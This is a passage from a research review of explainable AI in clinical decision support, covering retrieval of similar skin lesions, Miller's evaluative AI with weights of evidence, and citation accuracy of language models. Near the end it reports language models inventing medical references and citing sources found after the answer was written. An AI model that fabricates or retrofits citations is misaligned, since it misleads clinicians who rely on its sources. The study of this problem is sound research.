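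Part of this change may have come from readers seeing many ordinary moles and learning that most lesions in the test were harmless, which they could have learned from the instructions without seeing similar cases. But if readers had only become more willing to call lesions harmless, they should also have missed more melanomas, and they missed fewer (14 of 64 instead of 21). The numbers are small, but the retrieved cases, or at least their labels, seem to have helped readers tell melanomas from harmless lesions.

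The average change in confidence was more appropriate than in the PathSearch study. On a five-point scale, confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct answers and only from 2.72 to 2.90 for wrong ones. But five of the nine participants became more confident in their wrong answers, one by more than a full point, while the other four became less confident in theirs.

### When the display has no majority to copy

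*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, 2020) reports a much larger experiment. It is unusually informative because it compared similar cases directly with a plain prediction. The 302 participants came from 41 countries. More than half were certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners.

The researchers trained one neural network and presented its output in three ways. As a fourth kind of support, they used the answers that 511 people had given about the same pictures in an earlier study. Each batch had 28 pictures, four for each of the seven diagnoses. Participants diagnosed each picture first without support and then with one of the four kinds, which the researchers randomized and spread evenly across the diagnoses.

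| Support | What the participant saw | Average time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | The lesion only | 5.6 seconds | 63.6% |
| Network's probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | 77.0% |
| Network's probability of malignancy | One percentage | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar cases | The four closest past pictures for each of the seven diagnoses | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
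| Crowd's answers | How often earlier participants had chosen each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

The network's probabilities, shown as seven percentages, helped participants a great deal. Similar cases took more than three times as long to use and did not improve accuracy. Participants again worked alone first before receiving any kind of support, so that can't explain the difference. The probabilities and the similar cases came from the same network, so the difference must lie in how they were presented. Participants could enlarge the small pictures, but they rarely did, and they did so less and less as they went on.

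The layout probably matters most. For every lesion, the screen showed 28 pictures: four harmless moles, four melanomas, and four of each other diagnosis. Because the labels were always evenly split, participants could not get an answer by counting them and had to judge by eye which group looked most like the lesion. Similar cases are supposed to make this comparison possible, but it did not help in this experiment. The layout resembles what SMILY's pathologists had asked for, which was to see the closest images from other diagnoses.

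Tschandl and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the form of support has to fit the task. A participant can't choose among seven diagnoses from a single probability of malignancy, although it might help with the simpler decision of whether to take a biopsy. Similar cases take more time and thought because the participant has to work out the diagnosis from the resemblance. Tschandl and colleagues add that similar cases might still help if they were shown differently, for example with tools for refining the search like SMILY's.

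The setting also put slow forms of support at a disadvantage. Participants used a website built mainly for phones and, without support, spent about five seconds on a lesion. A dermatologist deciding on surgery might be willing to spend more than 16 seconds looking at past cases. The experiment ran in 2019 and early 2020, and retrieval has improved since, so the results are better evidence about that display than about similar cases in general.

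Even the network's probabilities, the kind of support that worked, raised individual clinicians on average only to the network's own level. Participants who saw them scored 77.0%, while the network averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, which is the fair comparison because each batch contained every diagnosis equally often. The result clearly exceeded the network's own only when the researchers pooled several people's answers and combined them with the network's probabilities, which scored 81.0% against 76.9% for the network alone.

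Participants were more likely to switch to the network's first choice when the network gave it a much higher percentage than their own diagnosis. Those who kept a different diagnosis had usually picked one that the network ranked second or third. A percentage for each diagnosis lets a doctor see how strongly the network favours another diagnosis over hers. Six labelled lesions can show this roughly, since a majority of six to none is stronger than four to two, but twenty-eight lesions in equal groups cannot.

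### Why the two skin studies disagree

Gassner and colleagues knew of the earlier failure and suggested that doctors had rejected similar cases because they could not see how the search worked. They therefore trained their retrieval network on both the images and their saliency maps. But the Zurich readers never saw the maps, so any benefit must have come from a better search.

Adding the maps to the search method raised the share of the six closest lesions with the right diagnosis from 65% to 81%, averaged over the seven diagnoses. These better matches could explain some of the difference between the two studies. The mix of test pictures could explain more, because the Zurich set was mostly ordinary moles and the earlier experiment used all seven diagnoses equally.

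A difference between the displays suggests a simpler explanation than either of these. Anyone could read a prediction off the colored edges in the Zurich display, but the other display contained no prediction. If so, the Zurich readers benefited from the network's prediction, much as the participants who saw percentages did, and the pictures contributed little.

This is a plausible reading of two studies, but they differ in many other ways and nobody has shown it to be true. It would be easy to test. One group of readers could see six retrieved lesions with their diagnoses, another the same lesions without diagnoses, and a third only a tally of the diagnoses, such as "five melanomas, one harmless mole". If the tally worked as well as the full display, the pictures would not be helping readers decide.

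The pictures might still be useful when the prediction is wrong. In a follow-up with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the network's probabilities so that they favored a random wrong diagnosis. Participants gained a median of 9.5 points with the real probabilities but lost a median of 6.3 with the altered ones, and those at every level of experience were susceptible. The researchers ran this test only with percentages. Participants who could also see the supposedly similar past lesions might have noticed that none looked like the one on the screen, but the researchers leave open whether any kind of explanation would protect people from wrong predictions.

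The benefit also depends on a reader's experience and confidence. Experts gained 13.4 points from the network's probabilities when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, and nothing when they were sure. The least experienced participants changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts, and tended to accept a contradiction from the network even when they had felt sure. In Zurich, too, the weakest readers gained the most, but only the two strongest did better than the vote. Readers may need to know a good deal about skin already to get more from similar cases than a count of their labels.

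Similar cases may have uses other than quick diagnosis. A 2020 pilot study by Sadeghi and colleagues examined them as an aid to interpretation and education. According to Gassner and colleagues' summary, users found the search engaging and easy to use but did not yet trust it enough for routine work.

### Newer studies in radiology

Past cases can be useful to radiologists because many of the diseases they look for are rare. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (2025) deals with growths in and around the eye, which most radiologists seldom see. Each of the 36 participants read four cases with the search tool and four without it, in a balanced order, so practice should not favor the tool. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that retrieval helps. But because they compared only reading with the tool and reading without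 it, the study can't separate the effect of seeing the past cases from the effect of reading their diagnoses.

*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) reports a smaller test on diseases that scar or inflame the lungs. Two residents and an expert read scans from 14 patients with and without the search tool. Accuracy was 53.6% with the tool and 35.7% without it. The paper describes this difference only as a trend, and with 14 patients it could be due to chance.

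In the lung study, readers using the tool spent 54 seconds on the scan itself instead of 104, but 81 seconds on research instead of 31. They were no faster overall, and they moved about 50 seconds of attention from the patient's scan to other material. Whether this helps depends on the quality of that material. The tool's results matched the right disease pattern 73.4% of the time. This figure is not strictly comparable with the readers' accuracy, because the paper scores the tool's results by marked region and the readers by their diagnosis, but here too the readers seem to have used only part of the information in the tool's labels.

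All these studies depend on the past cases having correct diagnoses. *Mind the gap*, a 2026 review of image retrieval in radiology, warns that even the most similar-looking case can mislead unless its diagnosis has been reliably confirmed, ideally by a tissue examination or another accepted test. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, a pathologist had examined the tissue for 786 of the 1,511 test pictures. Most of the other diagnoses were based on a lesion staying unchanged for more than a year and a half, or on agreement among experts. The researchers also left out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, which makes scoring fair but removes some of the cases in which a doctor would most want to see precedents.

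### Examples against highlights and confidence scores

The Zurich pattern, in which people improve but mostly stay below the model, is common outside medicine too. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) reviews a group of experiments in which people who received a model's advice with an explanation did better than people working alone, and in some cases better than people who received only the advice. People did not outperform the model in any of these experiments, and the models were much more accurate than the people to begin with. Under these conditions, anything that makes people follow the model more often will raise their scores, so an explanation would look successful even if it only made people trust the model blindly.

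For this reason, Fok asks for complementary performance and also checks whether people could have reached it without the explanation. His table lists 29 comparisons of this kind from work up to 2023, on tasks from predicting apartment prices to judging whether a review is fake. Eighteen concern feature importance, meaning numbers or highlights that show which parts of the input counted most for the model. Only two use past or typical cases as examples.

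In one of these two studies, Taesiri and colleagues (2022) had people classify images with a model's help and showed them the nearest neighbours from the model's training data. The people and the model together did better than either alone. But the same was true when people saw only the model's prediction and confidence score. Fok therefore marks it as unclear whether the neighbours contributed anything.

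The other comparison, by Kim and colleagues (not the Kim who developed the Bayesian Case Model), also used image classification. It tested prototype-based explanations and attribution maps, which are similar to saliency maps. Neither led to complementary performance. Fok also cites Nguyen and colleagues (2021), who tested attribution maps on image classification and did not find complementary performance either.

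Highlights have no better record than examples when compared with a confidence score. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people used highlighted words to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and written reasons to solve logic problems. In both tasks, the people and the model together did better than either alone, but they also did so when the model gave only its answer and its confidence. In the cases in Fok's table where examples or highlights seemed to work, a confidence score had worked as well.

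This agrees with the result for the dermatologists, whom seven percentages helped more than 28 pictures. A confidence score takes a second to read, and if it is accurate, people can use it to judge when to doubt the model, which is most of what they need to know to outperform it. A retrieved case adds something only if it shows a person a mistake that the confidence score did not reveal. Fok argues that explanations help only when they let people check the answer, and he does not count nearest neighbours among those that do.

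### Diagnosing a picture without the patient

A reasonable objection to all this is that readers in the skin experiments had only the picture the network was given. Similar cases are supposed to let a doctor combine the program's evidence with what she knows about her patient, and these readers knew nothing about the patient beyond the picture.

Under such conditions, the network has used much of what the picture contains, so a reader has little to add. A bare prediction should then work well, and showing similar cases should seem a slower way to convey the same answer. Gassner and colleagues list the missing patient information as a limitation of their study and suspect that it made readers less accurate on difficult lesions. They also think this information would have helped with the 12 correct answers that readers changed to match the majority label.

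Researchers have rarely tested similar cases, so the wider literature can't show whether they lead to better decisions. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, searched for studies published between 2017 and August 2022 that compared clinicians with and without help from a neural network. They found 12 that qualified among 2,983 records and could combine the results of ten. With help, clinicians recognized 81.1% of skin cancers, compared with 74.8% without it, and correctly cleared 86.1% of harmless lesions, compared with 81.5%. Clinicians who were not dermatologists gained the most.

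These figures show that a network's advice tends to help. They provide very little information about the effect of showing evidence, since most of the networks gave only a diagnosis or a probability. Only two of the 12 studies included explanations, and both used similar images. One of the two, the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, was also the only study of the 12 to compare different ways of presenting a network's output.

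The other study, by Jain and colleagues, came closer to a real consultation. Twenty primary care physicians and twenty nurse practitioners worked through 1,048 cases, half of them with the program's help. Unlike participants in the other skin experiments, they had clinical information about the patients as well as the pictures. But the program showed similar images together with up to five predicted diagnoses and their confidence levels, so the study can't show whether the clinicians used the images to weigh the patient information or went by the predictions.

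## How can a system set out the evidence for and against each answer?

The doctors who saw 28 past lesions beside each new one had to work out for themselves which features counted for or against a diagnosis. A program can do part of that work by listing the findings in the current case and marking each as a reason for or against a particular answer.

Programs that give reasons usually give them only for the answer they recommend. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this is the wrong design for many important decisions.

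### Bluster and Prudence

Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, tells you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Miller calls Bluster's approach recommendation-driven support and Prudence's hypothesis-driven support. He calls his proposal for systems that behave like Prudence "evaluative AI".

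He has two main complaints about Bluster. People find it hard to judge how far to trust a recommendation, and once they have heard one, they tend to look for evidence that supports it and neglect other answers. They also have no say over which answers they get feedback on. Adding an explanation does little to help, because explanations usually just justify the recommendation. If a dermatologist asks why the program chose melanoma rather than a harmless mole, she gets reasons for melanoma and reasons against a harmless mole. If she suspects the mole is harmless and wants the best reasons for thinking so, the program doesn't offer any.

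A recommendation also changes her question from which disease explains what she sees on the patient's skin to what explains the program's output. Miller thinks this conflicts with how experts make decisions. He relies on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that experienced people use intuition to reach a few likely explanations and then check them one at a time against the facts.

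One study he cites, by Rudolph, followed trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If this holds more widely, a program can help a doctor most by showing her the evidence against the answer she already favors.

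Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The program narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones, without saying which is most likely. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for and against it. The lesion's color, its location on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of color count against it. She can then review the evidence for and against melanoma in the same way, and she makes the diagnosis herself. The screen could also show similar past cases as evidence.

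Even this screen gives some advice, since a doctor may skip the four diagnoses that the program rates as unlikely. Miller accepts some such steering, and says only that the system doesn't *necessarily* recommend an answer. He intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He thinks Bluster may be the better adviser when decisions are trivial, hurried or very numerous.

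### Giving each finding a weight

A list of reasons is more useful if it shows how strong each one is. The *weight of evidence*, a measure that I. J. Good described and that Alvarez Melis and colleagues applied to explaining models in 2021, does this with one formula:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding | h) / P(finding | not h) ]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "this patient has flu", and P(finding | h) is the probability of the finding if h is true. The weight is positive if the finding is more likely when h is true than when h is false, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely.

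The logarithm makes the weights easy to combine. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Bayes' theorem implies that a finding multiplies the odds by the ratio inside the brackets. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

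"Prior" means before the finding and "posterior" means after it. Suppose 30% of patients who come to a clinic in winter have flu. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and in 20% of the others. Having no cough is evidence against flu, because only 20% of patients with flu have no cough, compared with 50% of the others. The table shows the calculation for a patient with a fever but no cough, using natural logarithms.

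| Finding | Weight of evidence | Log odds of flu | Probability of flu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | −0.85 | 30% |
| Fever | log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 | +0.54 | 63% |
| No cough | log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 | −0.38 | 41% |

A program that reported only the 41% would hide the substantial evidence on both sides. The weights also let a doctor correct the calculation using what she knows. If the patient has been taking a medicine that stops anyone from coughing, the missing cough means nothing, so she can cross out the −0.92 and return to 63%. If an outbreak has raised the share of her patients with flu to half, she can keep both weights and change the starting point, which gives 62%.

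Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, build this kind of correction into the formula by multiplying each feature's weight by a number for how important the decision-maker considers that feature. In their example, a program treats dense hair in a skin photograph as strong evidence about the lesion. The clinician knows that hair is irrelevant and in effect multiplies its weight by zero.

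### When two findings are really one

Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent given the hypothesis. Among patients with flu, those with a fever must be just as likely to cough as those without, and the same must hold among patients who don't have flu. Symptoms are often not independent in this way.

Suppose the patient also says that she feels hot, and that in this clinic the patients who feel hot are exactly those with a fever. On its own, feeling hot has the same weight as fever, +1.39. A program that adds it to the other two weights raises the probability of flu from 41% to 73%, although the doctor has learned nothing new. The correct weight for a further finding compares its probability with and without flu among patients who already have the earlier findings. Everyone with a fever feels hot, with or without flu, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero. Real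 findings usually overlap only partly, which makes the error smaller, but five bars that all reflect one underlying fact can make a weak case look strong.

Correct weights for combinations of findings are hard to estimate, because larger combinations occur in fewer past patients. Many programs therefore assume independence anyway. A classifier that does so is called *naive Bayes*. When it chooses between two answers, it adds the weights to the prior log odds, and the sum converts exactly to the probability that the model reports.

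The display is then both a mechanistic and an evidential explanation, which makes the method a borderline case for this report. A doctor can read the +1.39 as part of how the program reached 41%, or as a fact about how often flu patients have a fever. That fact would be just as useful to her if a neural network had produced the 41% without using the weight, but the display would no longer describe the model.

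With three or more answers, adding up the weights for one answer doesn't give its exact probability, even in a naive Bayes model. Suppose low, medium and high house prices are equally common, and that 90% of low-priced houses, 50% of medium-priced ones and 10% of high-priced ones are old. Suppose the same percentages have poor kitchens. "Not medium" combines the low and high bands, where half of all houses are old and half have poor kitchens, so neither feature has any weight for or against a medium price. Adding the two weights therefore leaves the probability of a medium price at 33%. But a house with both features is probably low-priced, and the model gives a medium price a probability of only 23%.

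### The same weights shown in three ways

Le and colleagues tested Miller's proposal on a task of this kind. They asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and construction quality. A naive Bayes model supplied the weights, which appeared as blue bars for evidence in favor and red bars for evidence against.

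One group saw the model's answer and the weights for that answer. Another saw the same weights but was not told the answer or which price band the weights referred to. This second design is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they receive advice. The hypothesis-driven group could look at the weights for all three price bands but did not see the model's answer.

Participants judged 12 houses, dividing 100 points among the three bands to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was right about six and wrong about six. They measured decision quality with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the likelihood a person gives her chosen answer and 1 if that answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong answer given with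 the same confidence scores 0.81.

| | Answer and its weights | Unlabelled weights only | Weights for all three answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

In the two groups that never saw the model's answer, "reliance" means that a participant's answer agreed with it.

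The hypothesis-driven group had the best Brier score, but its advantage was small, with an effect size *r* of 0.196 against the recommendation group and 0.245 against the group with unlabelled weights (researchers usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). Compared with the recommendation group, it followed the model's mistakes much less often (*r* = 0.449) but went against the model's correct answers somewhat more often (*r* = 0.246). The groups did not differ significantly in the time they took.

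Over-reliance was almost the same in both groups that did not see an answer, so the reduction in over-reliance probably came from hiding the recommendation rather than from showing evidence for every option. The extra evidence seems to have helped people when the model was right, cutting under-reliance from 41.2% to 24.4% (*r* = 0.387), presumably because a red bar is of little use to people who don't know what it is evidence against.

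Any design that makes people less likely to follow the model also has a large advantage when the model is wrong half the time. Compared with the recommendation, the hypothesis-driven display reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and with right ones by 6.6. If those reductions stayed the same for a better model, they would cancel out at an accuracy of about 76%, and above that the recommendation would produce more correct answers. Experimenters often use a system of about this accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies with 35 participants, simulated one that was right 75% of the time. The break-even point could be different in practice, because people might trust a better model more, and in medicine one kind of mistake may be far worse than another. But the house-price result doesn't justify hiding the answer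 of a model that is right 95% of the time.

None of the groups did well in absolute terms. All three averages were worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by always giving her chosen answer a likelihood of 50%, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were members of the public, and half of the houses were ones that had misled the model.

Le and colleagues then asked another 95 people to do the task and explain each choice in writing. On 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw the weights for all three bands mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did. People with unlabelled weights tended to ignore them and reason from the facts about the house. Seeing the weights for all three bands also showed participants when the model's evidence did not clearly favor one band. For one house, the evidence for low and medium prices was about equally strong, and several people wrote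 that either was possible.

Another house's actual price was high, but all its weights supported a medium price and the evidence against a high one was strong. Every participant in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". When the model has learned misleading weights for a case, withholding its answer doesn't protect people, because they can read the answer from the bars.

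### Findings in a photograph

A photograph of a mole doesn't come with a list of facts the way a house does, so a program first has to find features in the picture that a doctor would recognize. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that attempts this for the seven diagnoses in the HAM10000 collection of skin images. The user uploads a picture and picks a diagnosis, and the tool shows how strongly each feature counts for or against it.

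The tool can find features in two ways. The first uses 12 named concepts, such as "regular streaks" or "irregular pigmentation", which the program learned from a different collection of pictures that had these labels. In the second, the program finds recurring patterns by itself. These have no names, so the doctor sees "Feature 3" outlined in her patient's picture, together with five past pictures in which the program found the same pattern. The past pictures show her what the feature is, and the display doesn't use their diagnoses.

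In both versions, a neural network still turns the picture into numbers, but the weights of evidence replace its final step. The weights therefore describe how the tool gets from features to a diagnosis, but how it finds the features remains opaque. The change barely affected accuracy. On 140 test pictures, the best of the three networks scored 80.3 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, the version with eight unnamed features scored 80.6, and the version with named concepts scored 79.5.

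Le and colleagues take these scores as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but a program can reach the right diagnosis using a feature labeled "irregular streaks" that actually responds to something else in the picture. A dermatologist would have to check the features, and the paper leaves evaluation by experts to future work.

*Designing for Complementarity* (Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype for diagnosing thyroid disease that follows Miller's proposal. The prototype shows which test results count for or against a diagnosis, what changes in the results would point to a different one, and similar past patients, but gives no direct recommendation. Eight people, including two clinicians, took part in its design.

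### Nine infants and a graph

A Norwegian team came to a similar design by watching clinicians at work. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the development of a program that uses a three-minute video to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder. Specialists rely heavily on intuition and usually can't make a confident diagnosis until the child is between one and two years old. Over 18 months, the program assessed nine infants, and three clinicians saw its estimates after they had decided on further treatment.

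The developers expected the clinicians to ask how the program worked. Asking the clinicians what they needed had produced no useful answer, so the developers showed them only the program's estimate and waited for questions. The estimate for the second infant was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the infant. One of them asked whether she could see what the program had detected in the video.

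The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three saw the same thing, so they added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch. The third infant's overall estimated risk was 8%, but it rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and judged that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence.

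The program and the clinicians clearly disagreed about only one child, the eighth. The program estimated the risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said one of them. She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

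Strictly speaking, the program gave a recommendation, since it led with one number. The graph also shows only where in the video to look, without listing findings for and against, so the clinician has to decide what is there. Sporsem and colleagues count the program as evaluative because the clinicians could test the estimate against their own judgement. They also warn that a clinician who finds a clenched fist in a high-risk stretch may conclude, with no support from anything on the screen, that the program noticed the fist too, and trust it as she would a colleague who reasons as she does. When the program's estimate differs from hers, she may doubt her own judgement first.

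The study shows that three clinicians were willing to use such a graph, but it did not measure whether their decisions were more accurate. Two of its authors had worked on the project and served as informants, though they took no part in collecting or analyzing the data. One of them may profit if the program reaches the market.

The eighth infant also shows why reliance can be a crude measure of success. The clinicians neither accepted the 76% nor dismissed it, and watching the infant more closely may have been the best response whether or not the estimate was right. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers should look beyond trust, reliance and performance on the program's own task, because these measures can miss how clinicians use such tools successfully.

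### Arguments that doctors would not repeat

Physicians were less impressed by arguments that a program generated in a fixed form. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians from two German hospitals each read reports on ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness, and decided whether the cause was an epileptic seizure, fainting or a psychogenic seizure, which has psychological causes. They then rated three arguments for a diagnosis.

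The first argument listed two features of the case that supported the diagnosis. The second described what would have to be different for each of the other two diagnoses to be likely, and the third gave reasons for ruling those two out. The physicians rated the simple list of supporting features highest for both clarity and plausibility, but most said they would not use any of the three arguments to explain the case to a colleague.

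This is surprising because they often ruled out other diagnoses in their own written explanations. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the program was or how certain its answer was. They also disliked getting the same form of argument for every patient, however easy or difficult the case.

The study provides little evidence about Miller's proposal, because all three arguments defended one diagnosis and none gave evidence against it. It also measured opinions rather than the effect on diagnoses. Diagnoses had little room to improve, because all eight physicians were right about eight of the ten patients before seeing any argument.

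To build the first argument, the researchers began with the two features that most influenced the model. If medical experts had not listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that was on the list. This makes the argument more sensible to a doctor but less faithful to the model. It also keeps the doctor from seeing when the model relied on something irrelevant, which would be a good reason to doubt the model.

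### More work, and no answer at the end

When Miller described Bluster and Prudence in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But Prudence is less appealing at the end of a long shift than in a lecture hall. Miller cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance somewhat, but participants liked those designs least. He expects the same of evaluative AI, and predicts that many people will choose less work and get worse results.

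He concedes that his design will probably take more effort to use than a recommendation, but argues that people may have to accept this if they want better decisions. He adds that a program can still save effort compared with no help at all, for example by showing only the likely answers and the most important evidence. Sporsem and colleagues agree that replaying videos slows clinicians down, and warn that this may disappoint a hospital that bought the program to save time.

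In the house-price experiment, the hypothesis-driven group took no longer than the recommendation group and did not find the task significantly harder. But it did not feel more in control, which is one of the main benefits Miller promises. Each participant saw only one design, so they could not compare it with another.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) had 16 clinicians work with and without an interactive aid. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the average for the seven junior clinicians fell from 51.5 to 45.7 with the aid, a statistically significant change. The average for the nine senior clinicians fell by a similar amount, from 44.4 to 38.4, but this could have been chance. The senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticizing the aid's output, which suggests that more checking doesn't have to feel like more work,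 although the study doesn't isolate the effect of showing evidence on both sides.

Another objection is that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller calls this a very real risk, but hopes that people will pay more attention to evidence they have asked for about an answer they are already considering. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), many clinicians used pieces of information from a program to interpret measurements or to form and check treatment plans, while some resisted using such information in their decisions at all.

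The under-reliance in the house-price experiment is a harder objection to answer. A person who weighs the evidence herself will sometimes reject a correct answer that she would have accepted from Bluster. Le and colleagues consider this modest increase in under-reliance acceptable because over-reliance fell by more. That is reasonable when the model is often wrong, but less so when it is rarely wrong.

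Evidence on several options may be most useful when there is no single right answer. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes a system that helps physicians compare reasonable treatments, identify what they must find out before starting one, and plan what to do if conditions change. In a test outside ordinary care, physicians who used the system described the possible treatments more fully, including when each would be suitable and when to change the plan. The study did not measure whether patients benefited, nor did it compare these physicians with the specialist teams that might otherwise discuss such cases.

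For doctors who do want an answer, Miller suggests a compromise. The program can withhold its answers while the doctor explores the evidence and chooses, then show the ones it ranks most likely if they conflict strongly enough with her choice. She would still have to weigh the evidence herself, but she would get a second opinion when it could change her decision.

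## What do people do with cited sources and quoted passages?

Advice can also come with a document to check it against. Suppose the dermatologist decides to remove the mole, but her patient takes a blood thinner. She asks a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, whether the patient should stop the drug first. The model answers that the patient can keep taking it and links to a guideline. The link helps her only if the guideline supports the answer and she reads it, and neither is certain.

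### Finding a source before or after the answer

Many assistants search for sources before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup. The program divides guidelines and papers into short chunks and finds those closest to the question by comparing embeddings, as in the search for similar moles. The language model then receives these chunks with the question and writes its answer. This tends to improve answers, but they can still contain false statements.

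Other systems write the answer first and then search for a passage that supports it, so the guideline played no part in the answer. If someone deleted it from the archive, the model would give the dermatologist the same advice, and the program would look for another source. If the model had instead written that the patient should stop the drug five days earlier, the program would have searched for a passage recommending that, and the medical literature is large enough that it might well have found one.

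In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) gave language models a claim, the verdict on it and some numbered passages, and asked for an explanation that cited the passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. The verdict was "false", and the model cited a passage stating that Facebook doesn't make donations based on shares. That passage is a good reason to reject the claim, but Xing and colleagues intended their system to explain the verdicts of a separate classifier, which might have reached "false" for some other reason, such as the claim's wording.

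A model that searches first may still have learned the answer in training and cited whichever passage agreed with it. One way to find out is to change or remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) examined five fact-checking systems this way in *Explaining the role of evidence in data-driven fact-checking*. Where such tests were possible, they were often a better guide to which evidence mattered than the systems' own explanations.

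### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure whether the sources support the text, which is easier than measuring what people do with them. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's claims that the cited sources support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. The table shows an invented answer about a blood pressure drug.

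| Sentence in the answer | Sources cited | What the sources contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | A and B | Two trials in which it did |
| It is safe during pregnancy. | C | A trial that excluded pregnant women |
| Patients take it once a day. | None | – |

The sources support only the first of the three sentences, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%.

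A program could raise precision to 100% by dropping source C, but recall would stay at 33% and the claim about pregnancy would still have no support. This is why researchers report both numbers. If the program instead kept C and cited the package leaflet for the third sentence, recall would rise to 67% and precision to 75%.

Both measures count the claim about pregnancy as one error, the same as a missing citation for the dosing schedule. They also don't measure truth, since the third sentence may be correct without a citation and trial A may have been badly run. A system that finds its sources after writing the answer could also score 100% on both.

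Some systems quote the source word for word, so a program can catch invented quotations by simple text matching. This check doesn't catch a quotation that leaves out an important condition from the next sentence.

Checking by hand whether a source supports a statement is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built a tool called SourceCheckup that does this. They used it on five models' answers to 1,200 medical questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of a statement and a source. The judge was GPT-4, and its judgements matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That is good enough to detect large differences between models, but not to draw much from small ones.

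*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that retrieves and cites medical sources in several passes. The method achieved better citation precision and recall than strong existing methods, and the paper's automatic scores correlated well with the judgements of professional experts.

### Invented papers and papers that don't support the claim

A medical citation can fail because the paper doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. *Med-V1* (2026) checks for both problems. It first tries to match each reference to an article in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and then checks whether that article supports the claim. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with several citation formats. Both models produced the largest number of supported claims when they wrote references in the Vancouver style, a format common in medical journals that gives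 authors, title and journal, and the fewest when asked for only an article's identification number. A model probably has more trouble recalling an arbitrary string of digits than a title, and a single wrong digit can lead to an unrelated paper.

Models still often invent papers when they have to name the reference themselves. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. They counted a reference as fabricated if it matched no indexed paper.

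| Models | Fabricated | Correct in every detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 26 models, released 2023 to 2026 | 55.4% | 14.9% |
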